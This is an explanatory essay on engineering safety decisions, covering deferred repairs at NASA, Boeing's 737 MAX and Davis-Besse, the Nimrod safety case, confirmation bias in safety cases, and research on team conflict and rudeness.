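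The investigators linked these decisions to the assembly of the International Space Station. NASA had promised to launch Node 2, which would complete the core of the American part of the station, on 19 February 2004. The station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA wanted to show the White House and Congress that it could meet a deadline. By late summer 2002, meeting that date required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. In December, managers estimated that they would miss it by one to two months but kept it as the target.

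Senior managers told the investigators there was no undue pressure, but staff in both the shuttle and station programmes said there was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board believed the staff, but concluded only that the Node 2 date "may well have subtly influenced" the foam decisions. The evidence is mostly circumstantial. The managers who faced that date also departed from previous practice on foam when an anomaly could have delayed STS-113. Linda Ham, who attended the October review and later chaired the management team for Columbia's flight, did not challenge the case for flying at the time. On 21 January, with Columbia in orbit, she wrote to Dittemore that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". Her main concern was whether the rationale would hold up for the next launch.

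### How a near miss makes waiting easier

The shuttle had escaped more narrowly in December 1988, when debris knocked a heat-shield tile off Atlantis during the launch of STS-27R and exposed the metal skin to the heat of re-entry. The missing tile happened to be over a thick aluminium plate that covered an antenna. The mission's commander, Robert Gibson, told the investigators that without the plate the heat might have burned through.

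In one experiment in Dillon and Tinsley's 2008 paper on what people learn from near misses, participants judged the manager of an uncrewed spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another and avoided failure by luck in a third. Participants judged the lucky manager much as they judged the successful one, and more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

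In another experiment, participants controlled a Mars rover and chose whether to drive through bad weather or wait. Those who knew the rover had already come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to drive, even though everyone faced the same odds of damage.

How managers describe a near miss matters too, as in the hurricane and oil-rig studies by Tinsley and colleagues. Shuttle managers could have described STS-112 as a disaster that did not occur or as one that almost happened. Presenters told the readiness review about 112 flights without dangerous damage, which encourages the first, more complacent reading. If they had begun with the gouge and asked what the same piece of foam would do to a wing, the discussion might have been different.

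Unlike the rover's drivers, real engineers don't know the true odds, so a run of safe flights gives them some evidence about the risk, though weaker evidence than it feels. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that foam destroys one shuttle in 100 flights or one in 1,000. The chance of 112 safe flights is 0.99¹¹², or 32 per cent, at the higher risk and 0.999¹¹², or 89 per cent, at the lower. After 112 safe flights, the engineer should therefore lower the probability of the higher risk from 50 per cent to 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.89), or about 27 per cent. That is still far too likely to ignore, and the calculation leaves out the damage that engineers kept finding after landing.

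### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

The shuttle programme never settled on a repair for the foam before Columbia flew. Soon after the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX airliner, by contrast, the manufacturer and the regulator agreed that the model needed a repair. The aircraft had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017, with Boeing employees doing part of the certification work on the agency's behalf. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts that a Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed less than five months later, killing 157. In both cases a false sensor reading had set off MCAS.

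After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling a false reading, and Boeing began to change the MCAS software while the fleet kept flying. The FAA also analysed the risk and, according to Good Morning America, found the potential for more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life of about 45 years if MCAS stayed the same. House Democrats made the analysis public in December 2019.

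On 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, the FAA told other countries' regulators that it expected to make the software changes mandatory by April. Regulators grounded the aircraft that week, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020, about a year and a half after the April target. By then the FAA had required other changes too, so the software alone does not explain the delay, but the delay shows how far a repair date can move once people examine the system more closely.

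The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee wrote in a preliminary report that Boeing and the FAA had "gambled with the public's safety" after the first crash, Good Morning America reported. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) states that the majority staff prepared the final version, so the findings come from one party's staff. The FAA told CBS News that it would work with the committee on improvements and was already acting on its own reviews of the crashes and on independent ones.

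The estimate of 15 crashes describes what would happen without a repair. Whether to keep flying until April depended on a much smaller number, the expected accidents in the repair window. It can be derived from the published estimate with some assumptions about the fleet, which are round numbers chosen here for illustration:

- Over 45 years, an average of 3,000 aircraft are in service. This would be about right if Boeing delivered 4,800 aircraft and each flew for 28 years. The total is 3,000 × 45, or 135,000 aircraft-years.
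- Fifteen crashes in 135,000 aircraft-years is one crash per 9,000 aircraft-years.
- The repair window lasts six months, from the Lion Air crash to the end of April 2019, with an average of 300 aircraft flying. (Airlines had 387 when the grounding began.) That makes 150 aircraft-years.
- The expected number of crashes is 150 ÷ 9,000, or about 0.017, which is roughly a 1 in 60 chance of a crash.

Spreading the 15 crashes evenly over 45 years would give one every three years, or 0.17 in six months. That is ten times too high, because the fleet in the repair window was only a tenth of its assumed average size. The smaller fleet lowered the expected number of crashes but did not change a passenger's risk on each flight.

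The answer is only as good as the crash rate behind it. The next table keeps the same 150 aircraft-years and changes the rate.

| True rate compared with the estimate | Aircraft-years per crash | Expected crashes in six months | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As estimated | 9,000 | 0.017 | 1.7% |
| 5 times higher | 1,800 | 0.083 | 8% |
| 10 times higher | 900 | 0.17 | 15% |
| 60 times higher | 150 | 1.0 | 63% |

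The last row comes from a rough check that was possible before the second crash. If an average of 100 aircraft had flown for the 18 months before the Lion Air crash, the type had one crash in 150 aircraft-years. A single accident is a poor basis for a rate, and nobody would have done this calculation if the accident had not happened. The new instructions to pilots could also have lowered the risk afterwards. Still, if the true rate had been one crash in 9,000 aircraft-years from the start, the chance of a crash in those 18 months was only about 1 in 60. That gave the FAA a reason to ask how much its estimate relied on pilots responding correctly.

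How long the fleet flies unrepaired also matters. If an average of 500 aircraft had kept flying without the repair for two years, the expected number of crashes would have been 0.11 even at the estimated rate, so an argument for flying until April does not justify flying until the repair is ready.

### Seven weeks at Davis-Besse

The decision to keep operating was examined more closely at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio owned by FirstEnergy. In 2001, operators at another plant found cracks in the nozzles, the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a nozzle broke off, cooling water would escape from the reactor. In August, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to combine it with a refuelling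 stop planned for the end of March 2002.

According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the NRC's staff concluded in September that Davis-Besse met only one of five safety principles, and later doubted even that one. In a paper proposing a shutdown order, the staff wrote that the company had not given enough information to justify waiting beyond December. On 21 November the agency's executive director, Travers, sent the draft order to the commissioners. He told them in *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01* that the staff intended to issue it after at least five working days and that it would require the plant to shut down by 31 December.

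At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to avert it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down by 16 February, lower its operating temperature from 605°F to 598°F (about 318°C to 314°C) until then, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. The NRC accepted within days. One NRC official later described the measures as window dressing, because such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow a crack in seven weeks. Staff thought the operator would make a real difference, but the NRC learned after approving the delay that the operator would also have other duties.

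The NRC had estimated the chance of a cracked nozzle causing a serious leak at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance of such a leak damaging the reactor core at about 1 in 370, for a combined risk of about 1 in 18,500 per year. Its later written assessment put the risk over the seven-week extension at 1 in 200,000, although converting the annual figure directly gives roughly 1 in 140,000. NRC guidance on relaxing a plant's technical rules treats any risk above 1 in 2 million as unacceptable, so even the lower estimate was ten times the limit. Officials later told GAO that they had used a different number, but the auditors found no record of it. The officials also argued that the risk was temporary and that the agency had allowed much higher risks at other plants.

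The plant shut down in February, and in early March the company found a large cavity in the vessel head, next to one of the nozzles (NRC, 2002). It was about the size of a pineapple. Boric acid in the leaking cooling water had eaten through six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held in the water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. The plant did not restart until 2004.

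The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the agency had informally come to require absolute proof of danger before shutting down a plant. GAO saw the same problem with the burden of proof, because only an inspection could prove that the nozzles leaked, and the plant had to shut down for the inspection.

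Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, rejected most of this on behalf of the Commission, which he chaired. He wrote that the relevant experts had unanimously found no significant safety concern that ruled out the extra weeks. He added that the 31 December date had never been rigid and that an order would not have required absolute proof. He also noted that the inspection found cracks of the size and type the staff had predicted. Because nobody had known about the corrosion, he called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to criticise the decision over the cavity.

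His last point is a fair warning about outcome bias. If the staff could not have expected corrosion, its discovery is not evidence that they judged badly. But the inspection results are also an outcome, and the Commission can't use them to defend the staff while excluding the cavity. GAO's consultants argued that the staff should have expected corrosion. Staff knew that cooling water was leaking, French plants had found corrosion from such leaks, and a 1987 industry study had reported rates of up to four inches a year. At that rate, seven weeks could remove half an inch of steel. The NRC's calculation left out corrosion and gave no margin of error.

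The comparison with the NRC's own risk limit does not depend on hindsight. But longer delays probably mattered more than the seven weeks, which did not create the cavity. For more than a decade, FirstEnergy had put off a modification that would have made the vessel head easier to inspect, mainly because of its cost. During an earlier shutdown, workers had left some boric acid deposits in place because of the restart schedule.

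### When waiting is the safer choice

A hurried repair can leave the original fault in place or add a new one. In 1997, small pieces of foam began to come off part of the shuttle's tank earlier in the launch than usual. Engineers traced the change to a new blowing agent, the chemical that makes the foam expand, which NASA had adopted to protect the ozone layer. Over the next nine missions, they thinned the foam and drilled vent holes in it, partly because they misunderstood what made it come off. The shedding returned to its previous level but did not stop.

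After Columbia, critics of the repairs to the rest of the fleet argued in a piece published by SpaceRef that NASA had committed to an early launch date before it properly understood why foam came loose, and that the date then drove engineering decisions. When the shuttle flew again in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off another part of the tank.

Whether more testing is worth the wait depends on how long a bad repair would go unnoticed. Suppose engineers can install a repair now, with a 10 per cent chance that it introduces a new fault as dangerous as the old one. Two more months of testing would cut that chance to 2 per cent but leave the old fault in place meanwhile. If a new fault would remain for a year, the extra 8 percentage points of risk from installing now add an expected 0.08 × 12, or about one month, of exposure. That is less than the two months added by waiting, so installing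 now is safer. If a new fault would remain for three years, the figure is 2.9 months and waiting is safer. The two options are equally safe at 25 months.

Stopping operations also causes problems. If STS-113 had slipped beyond early December 2002, the space station's crew would have stayed longer than the 180-day limit that flight surgeons had helped set. An unplanned reactor shutdown costs the owner money and removes electricity from the grid. The NRC had a formal goal of avoiding unnecessary burdens on operators. Grounding an airliner strands passengers and can put airlines in financial trouble.

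These arguments support different decisions. The danger of a hurried repair is a reason to schedule the repair later, but not to keep operating until then, because engineers can test a repair just as thoroughly while the aircraft are grounded. The cost of stopping is a reason to keep operating only if it outweighs the interim risk. The 737 MAX repair took a long time, and for most of that time the aircraft carried no passengers.

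### What a defensible deferral should record

The NRC's guidance already required it to record all important staff meetings, its data, methods and criteria, and the basis for each decision, including oral decisions. The record had to be detailed enough for authorised outsiders to examine the decision properly. For Davis-Besse, GAO found no record of the meeting that approved the delay. The NRC did not send FirstEnergy its assessment until December 2002, a year later, and GAO said it could not judge whether the decision had been reasonable. Meserve agreed that the staff should have documented their reasons earlier.

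The three cases suggest that someone who postpones a repair should write down, before the extra operation begins:

- What is wrong, what the organisation believes the cause to be, and which other causes it has not ruled out. At Davis-Besse this would have included corrosion.
- The interim risk per flight or per year and for the whole period, with a range and the limit that the organisation normally applies. If the risk exceeds the limit, the record should explain why this case is an exception.
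- Why the organisation is not stopping. This needs a separate answer from why the repair takes so long.
- Each temporary precaution, how much it reduces the risk, and who has checked that it is in place.
- What would end the deferral early, such as another loss of foam from the same place.
- The repair date, and the name of the person who may extend it. That person should not be the one whose schedule benefits.

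The NRC makes about 1,500 licensing decisions a year, so keeping a full record of every small postponement would be a heavy burden. The effort put into each record can reasonably depend on how much harm the fault could do.

Extensions need the most care because each one is easy to justify by itself. One seven-week extension may carry little risk, but eight of them add up to more than a year. The NRC had chosen 31 December to give plants a practical five months to prepare, and its staff struggled to explain why that day was any safer than 1 January. Almost any repair date is similarly hard to defend against a request for another week. It is better to count the interim risk from the day of discovery and to require the same approval for an extension as for the original deferral.

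## Documentation as the evidence a review works from

The people who approve a launch or extend a repair deadline rarely examine the hardware themselves. They read what others have written about it, so they can weigh a fault only if the documents mention it and they notice the mention.

### What reviewers need from a document

Suppose a board has to decide whether a pump can run through the winter, and its file contains the sentence "The pump seal is safe in cold weather." The board can't do much with that sentence until it also has:

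- a trail from the claim to the evidence, such as the number of the test report and the version of the seal that engineers tested
- the assumptions, for example that maintenance crews replace the seal every year
- the limits of the tests (if the coldest was at −5°C, the claim has no support at −20°C)
- whatever is still open, such as a leak in the third test that nobody has explained
- the name of anyone who disagreed, with their reasons and the answer they got.

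Engineers often track open items in a hazard log, a running list of things that could cause an accident. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* requires the log to show what people decided, when and why. For each hazard, the log must contain either a recommendation for further action or a record that someone has formally accepted the remaining risk, with a justification.

### Missing, late, inaccurate and unreadable documents

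Reviewers can easily notice a missing document if the rules list what the file should contain. Its absence does more harm when nobody expects the document, as when the readiness papers for Challenger left out the O-rings. Reviewers who read nothing about a hazard tend to assume that it doesn't exist or that somebody has dealt with it.

Even an accurate document can't inform a decision if it arrives afterwards. The NRC sent FirstEnergy its risk assessment for Davis-Besse a year after the decision. A report that arrives the night before a meeting is nearly as bad, because reviewers have time to read the conclusion but not to check it.

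Inaccurate documents can be worse than missing ones because reviewers act on them with confidence. The shuttle's tank project wrongly told a readiness review that the design of the foam ramp had not changed. Reviewers could have found the error only by checking the drawings.

An unreadable document states the fact correctly, but the reader doesn't find it or doesn't understand it. Responsibility is then hard to assign, because the writer disclosed the problem and the reader received the document. Demanding more documents, the obvious remedy when some are missing, makes this fault worse.

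### The Nimrod safety case

Most of these faults occurred together in the paperwork for the Nimrod, a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and had no fire suppression system. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

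*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and touched a duct carrying hot air. The manufacturers had created the danger in stages. They fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

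Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun the year before. BAE Systems, the aerospace company responsible for the aircraft's design, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team carried out the third, finishing in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

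Much of the work on the Nimrod safety case was collecting old design data and compliance papers, a task Haddon-Cave called archaeology. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss, its home base, had no part in the safety case and that very few of them knew it existed.

According to the inquiry's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards on the list "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified" when it finished. These groups overlap, and the fire hazard from the hot duct, listed as H73, was in both. For many of the open hazards, the company had offered only a vague recommendation of further work.

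BAE Systems handed over its work at meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. In his 2017 speech, he described the sign-off as a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

Both organisations that should have caught this signed off the work. The ministry's team had given the project to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision, and did not read the reports carefully or otherwise check them. QinetiQ never clarified its role and sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting. It then approved the work without reading any of the BAE Systems reports.

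An adviser with a copy of the hazard list and half an hour to check a few entries picked at random would almost certainly have found that the work was unfinished. If 40 per cent of the entries were open, the chance that five random entries were all closed was about 8 per cent (0.6⁵). With ten entries, it was 0.6 per cent.

The ministry's team then had to settle the remaining hazards itself. It classed H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave considered plainly wrong. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, nobody considered what the rupture meant for the safety case.

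Haddon-Cave put much of this down to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The shuttle managers had made the same argument from 112 flights. People who already believed the Nimrod was safe saw the safety case as a form to complete, and so had little reason to chase an open hazard.

It is less clear how much a deadline mattered. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had rushed the work and cut corners, but also that the company had planned and managed it badly. The whole safety case took about four years, which suggests that poor planning caused much of the hurry. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the inquiry's report, describes other pressures on the ministry's team, mainly from cost and workload. Its parent organisation had to cut output costs by 20 per cent in about five years. The team was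 also supporting operations in Iraq and Afghanistan, and keeping old aircraft in service because their replacement was late.

In 1998 an airworthiness review warned that the fleet was trying to do the same work with far fewer people. The notes of a ministry meeting dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The Nimrod team's leader, Group Captain George Baber, told the inquiry he had at times felt abandoned by his superiors. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the personal failures he found but did not excuse them.

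In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a website critical of the review, alleges that Haddon-Cave left out evidence that contradicted him. It argues that Baber should have inherited a continuous safety case task from his predecessors, and that he did more than they had by commissioning one.

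Haddon-Cave also concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. He knew where the fire had started when he reached that view, so hindsight may have biased it. The criticism of the handover does not have this weakness, because anyone could have counted the open hazards in 2004.

### The slide about Columbia's foam

The Nimrod's reviewers had not read the reports. In January 2003, NASA's staff did receive a briefing on the foam that had hit the space shuttle Columbia, but the most important fact in it was easy to miss. While the shuttle was still in orbit, engineers were trying to work out whether the foam had damaged its heat shield. They used a computer model called Crater, which estimates how deeply debris will penetrate the protective tiles. Boeing engineers summarised the test data behind the model on a PowerPoint slide.

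The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reproduced this slide in its report, with an analysis by Edward Tufte, an expert on the presentation of information. According to its title, the test data indicated "conservatism" for tile penetration. The word referred to the model, which had predicted more damage in the tests than the engineers observed, but a manager could easily take it to mean that the tiles had a margin of safety.

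Those tests had used pieces of foam of about 3 cubic inches. The engineers estimated that the piece that struck Columbia could be as large as 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times the volume. Later analysis reduced the ratio to about 400. A model that errs on the safe side for small pieces may not do so for a piece hundreds of times larger.

The slide did include this comparison, but in the last line, below a more prominent line that described the flight condition only as "significantly" outside the test data. The text had six levels of headings and bullet points, and the one number that undermined the title was near the lowest level. The slide also used "significant" or "significantly" five times, for differences that varied widely in size. Tufte suggested that the title should have described the models as irrelevant.

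The Columbia Accident Investigation Board argued that explanations and supporting detail are lost as information passes from analysts to senior managers. The Board could see how a senior manager might read a slide it examined without realising that the slide concerned a threat to the crew's lives. NASA also repeatedly gave investigators slides when they expected technical reports.

A clearer slide might not have saved Columbia. The slide dealt with tiles, but the foam broke a panel of a different material on the front edge of the wing. Managers had also grown used to foam strikes before anyone wrote the slide. Stanford Magazine's *Elemental Evidence* notes that not everyone accepts Tufte's analysis or his dislike of PowerPoint. The case for putting a test's limits next to its result is still strong, because a reader who sees "3 cubic inches tested, 1,920 expected" can judge the extrapolation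 without knowing anything about the model.

### Do safety cases encourage people to confirm what they already believe?

A safety case can include every test limit and still mislead if its writers only looked for reasons to call the system safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes this general objection to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). She argues that people concentrate on evidence that supports the goal they have been given. A team asked to show that an aircraft is safe will collect reasons why it is, but a team asked how it could catch fire would read the same records differently. She also worries that regulators adopt the outlook of the people presenting the case instead of challenging it.

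Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief, and to interpret evidence in its favour. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases had become self-fulfilling prophecies, and according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Leveson's criticisms echo his. Hobbs (2015) claims in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites the Nimrod as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe.

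Haddon-Cave himself still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and he blames the way the ministry commissioned them. Consultants who might never have seen an aircraft wrote long documents about it, and auditors checked that the process had been followed without asking whether the argument was any good. He recommended that the armed forces write the cases themselves with the help of operators and maintainers, keep them short, and call them "risk cases". The ministry kept safety cases for its aircraft, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual on them, *MASSC*, has a chapter on pitfalls, including those of the Nimrod case.

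Some engineers doubt that safety cases are especially prone to the bias. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft parts don't suffer from it just as badly. A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew of companies that submitted the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias among the assessors. These are personal observations, and bias is hard to see from inside. Civil aviation is also a less reassuring comparison after the 737 MAX, since Boeing's own employees did part of the certification work, so both systems may have the same problem.

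Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, reject some objections to them as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. But they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. They add that other safety activities could face the same questions.

The most specific remedy is to make the search for objections part of the work. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls an objection that could undermine the argument a "defeater", and requires the writers to search for defeaters systematically and record them with their answers. The method also includes a countercase, which argues for the opposite of the main claim. For the Nimrod, a countercase might have started from "fuel can reach the hot duct during refuelling" and asked for evidence against it. Thirty years without such a fire would have been weak evidence, because the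 refuelling equipment had been a permanent fitting for only about half that time. *Assurance 2.0* recommends searching for objections throughout the work, because outside reviewers usually come in only occasionally and near the end. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a similar search for AI systems, because a developer writing its own case may be trying to demonstrate safety rather than assess it impartially.

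Both sides of the dispute can cite the Nimrod case. Leveson can point out that three organisations produced and approved a safety case while the main danger was still listed as unresolved. Her opponents can reply that the independent adviser, whose job was to challenge the work, never read the reports. The bias is probably real, but abolishing safety cases would not remove it, because a board that wants to launch can read raw test results just as selectively. Making someone responsible for finding the flaw, and giving them time to look, would help more.

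### A short test for a review file

A reader can test one entry at a time with four questions:

1. Can I get from the claim to the original evidence?
2. Are the conditions of the test next to the conditions of use?
3. Does the entry give its assumptions, and the name of anyone who disagreed?
4. If the item is open, who owns it, when is it due, and what protects people until then?

Here are two invented entries for the same hazard.

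**Fails:** "Hazard 12, fuel leak near hot duct. Service experience indicates that the risk is low. Further work recommended. Status: tolerable."

The following hazard log entry gives a review adequate evidence: "Hazard 12 is that fuel from coupling C can drip onto a duct at 400°C in a bay with no fire suppression. Test report 7, page 12, covers leaks of up to 0.1 litres a minute, but the coupling can leak 2 litres a minute, so the test does not show that the duct is safe. The test also assumed intact insulation, but crews found gaps on two of nine aircraft. J. Patel (maintenance) wants the duct shut off on every flight, and the chief engineer's reply is attached. The hazard is open and assigned to M. Hughes, due 1 May. Until then, crews shut off the duct before refuelling and keep it off for the rest of the flight."

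The first entry gives no source, test condition, owner or date, and "tolerable" contradicts the recommendation of further work. The second passes even though it contains worse news, because a board could reasonably decide from it to stop flying.

The test can't detect a well-written falsehood or a hazard that nobody entered. The reader should therefore choose the entries, since a presenter is likely to pick good ones, and ask a maintenance engineer what is missing from the list. For at least one entry, it is also worth checking in the hangar that the duct is off.

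## Unresolved conflict and formal dissent

A good hazard log entry names anyone who disagreed and includes the answer they got. If nobody answers an objection, the disagreement usually continues after the meeting and can change what people are willing to say at the next one.

Task conflict is disagreement about the work, such as what the data show. Relationship conflict is personal friction, dislike or distrust between people who must work together. Two engineers who draw different conclusions from a leak test have a task conflict. If one of them thinks the other is protecting the supplier, they have a relationship conflict too.

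A conflict is unresolved if nobody with the authority to decide it has done so, or if it was decided without giving the losing side a reasoned answer. The dispute over Challenger's O-rings was unresolved at launch in the second sense, because Thiokol's managers had made a decision without explaining to Boisjoly and Thompson why the cold no longer mattered.

A conflict can be resolved without everyone agreeing. An engineer who gets a point-by-point answer may still think the decision is wrong, but knows which assumption the manager rejected and can raise the objection again if new data support that assumption.

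### How a technical dispute becomes personal

Suppose an analyst tells a safety review panel that a valve has too little margin. The valve's designer thinks he is saying she did her job badly, so she questions his experience instead of his figures. The chair is short of time and moves on without deciding the issue. Before the next meeting, both of them look for data that support their own side. By the third meeting, their colleagues see the valve as part of a personal quarrel and have stopped considering the figures.

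The first step in this example has some support in psychology. According to *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (de Wit, 2013), people can interpret a challenge to their view as a negative judgement of their ability. Once a dispute threatens people's self-image, they become more hostile and the dispute gets harder to manage.

Technical arguments do not always turn personal. One study followed 60 health care teams through three rounds of questionnaires, and task conflict predicted growing relationship conflict only in teams that thought they were performing badly. If engineering teams are similar, disputes are most likely to turn personal in programmes that are already late or in trouble.

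### What the studies of teams found

De Wit's chapter is based on a 2012 meta-analysis with Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn, which combined the results of 116 studies covering 8,880 groups. They measured how closely task, relationship and process conflict were each related to a group's performance, using correlations that run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Process conflict is disagreement about who should do what and how.

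In *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, Yuan, Yin and Sun later repeated the analysis with about twice as many results on task conflict, and added status conflict, in which members compete for rank within the team.

| Kind of conflict | Correlation with performance, de Wit | Correlation with performance, Yuan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Relationship | −0.16 | −0.28 |
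| Process | −0.15 | −0.33 |
| Status | not studied | −0.38 |

These correlations are modest, since −0.28 accounts for only about 8 per cent of the differences in performance between teams. Conflict was more closely related to how members felt about each other. In de Wit's data, trust had a correlation of −0.53 with relationship conflict and −0.45 with task conflict. An argument that doesn't harm the current decision may therefore still make people less willing to share information next time.

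The averages for task conflict also hide a wide range. Yuan and colleagues estimate that in 80 per cent of settings its correlation with performance lies between −0.48 and 0.30, so it goes with much worse results in some teams and better results in others. De Wit found three conditions under which the relation was more favourable:

- Task conflict did not go together with relationship conflict.
- The groups were top management teams. Their correlation was 0.09, compared with −0.21 for teams lower in the organisation.
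- The study measured the quality of decisions or financial results, and not overall performance.

The larger analysis supported the first condition but not the second. It partly supported the third, because task conflict looked worst when researchers measured general team effectiveness. The results on decision quality are the most relevant here, since a safety review exists to make a decision. They are also the most encouraging for people who want boards to argue.

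Most of this evidence can't establish causation. Poor performance may produce conflict as well as result from it, because a failing team has more to argue about. Yuan and colleagues found a more negative relation between conflict and performance when studies measured both at the same time, and when teams rated their own performance. Part of the small average relation for task conflict may therefore come from how researchers measured it. UIC Business' *The Myth of Productive Conflict*, an article from Yuan's own business school, states that all four kinds of conflict undermine team outcomes, which is a stronger claim than the data support for task conflict.

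### Rudeness in simulated emergencies

Experiments can separate cause from effect, and several have tested how mild hostility affects medical teams. For *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance* (2015), Riskin, Erez and colleagues recruited 72 staff from neonatal intensive care units in four Israeli hospitals. They formed 24 teams of one doctor and two nurses, and each team treated a mannequin representing a premature baby whose condition was getting worse.

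The teams believed that a visiting American expert was watching by webcam, but they were hearing recordings. Before they started, teams randomly assigned to the rude version heard that he was "not impressed with the quality of medicine in Israel". Ten minutes later, he said that medical staff like those he had seen in Israel wouldn't last a week in his department. The other teams heard neutral comments. The expert never criticised the teams' own work.

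Three judges watched the videos without knowing which version each team had heard, and scored each participant from 1 (failed) to 5 (excellent). Diagnosis scores averaged 2.6 after rudeness and 3.2 without it, and procedure scores averaged 2.8 and 3.3. The judges also thought that the insulted teams shared less information and seemed less comfortable asking each other for help. Poor information-sharing was associated with poor diagnosis, and reluctance to ask for help was associated with poorly performed procedures.

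That last pattern is the most interesting result for safety reviews, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the main effect. The experimenters assigned rudeness at random but not information-sharing, which the same judges scored with a single question while they were also scoring the diagnosis. A poor overall impression could therefore have lowered both scores. The tests of the main effect also treat 72 people as independent even though they were randomised as 24 teams, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

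A second randomised experiment, published in 2019, placed 76 trainee anaesthetists from three American centres in a simulated operation with hidden bleeding. An actor played the surgeon as either courteous or impatient. In the usable videos, 31 of 34 trainees (91 per cent) with the courteous surgeon performed at the expected level, compared with 21 of 33 (64 per cent) with the impatient one. The two groups rated their own performance about equally, so self-assessment is a poor way to detect the harm. The raters didn't know the study's purpose, but they could presumably hear how the surgeon behaved, which may have affected their scores.

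The systematic review *Interventions to Address Clinical Incivility in Nursing* describes a third trial with less clear results. In it, 58 nurses worked in small teams on a simulated resuscitation after an actor had been either rude or neutral to them. Overall scores for resuscitation and teamwork did not differ significantly between the two groups, but 66 per cent of the teams that met the rude actor gave two shocks, a major error under the protocol. None of the other teams did.

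The teams in these experiments were clinical and had minutes to act on a changing patient, whereas an engineering board can usually adjourn and reread the file. The hostility came from a stranger or a surgeon and was unrelated to any technical dispute, so the experiments test the effects of rudeness rather than unresolved conflict. They do show that mild hostility can impair skilled people at their own work, and engineers seem unlikely to be immune.

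### From conflict to a worse review

An engineer who expects a colleague to use every admission against her has a reason not to mention an odd reading. If she stays quiet, the board gets less information, much as the insulted medical teams did.

People in a dispute also begin to select data that supports their side. Suppose a seal passed seven tests and leaked in three, and one side presents the seven passes while the other presents the three leaks. A patient chair can still combine the two presentations to get all ten results. But if the people who would present the leaks have stopped coming to meetings because nobody answers them, the chair sees only seven passes and no sign that anything is missing.

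Organisational silence occurs when many people in an organisation withhold concerns because they expect speaking up to be useless or to harm them. The management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken introduced the term in 2000. Milliken and two colleagues later interviewed a small sample of 40 employees from several industries, and 85 per cent recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss.

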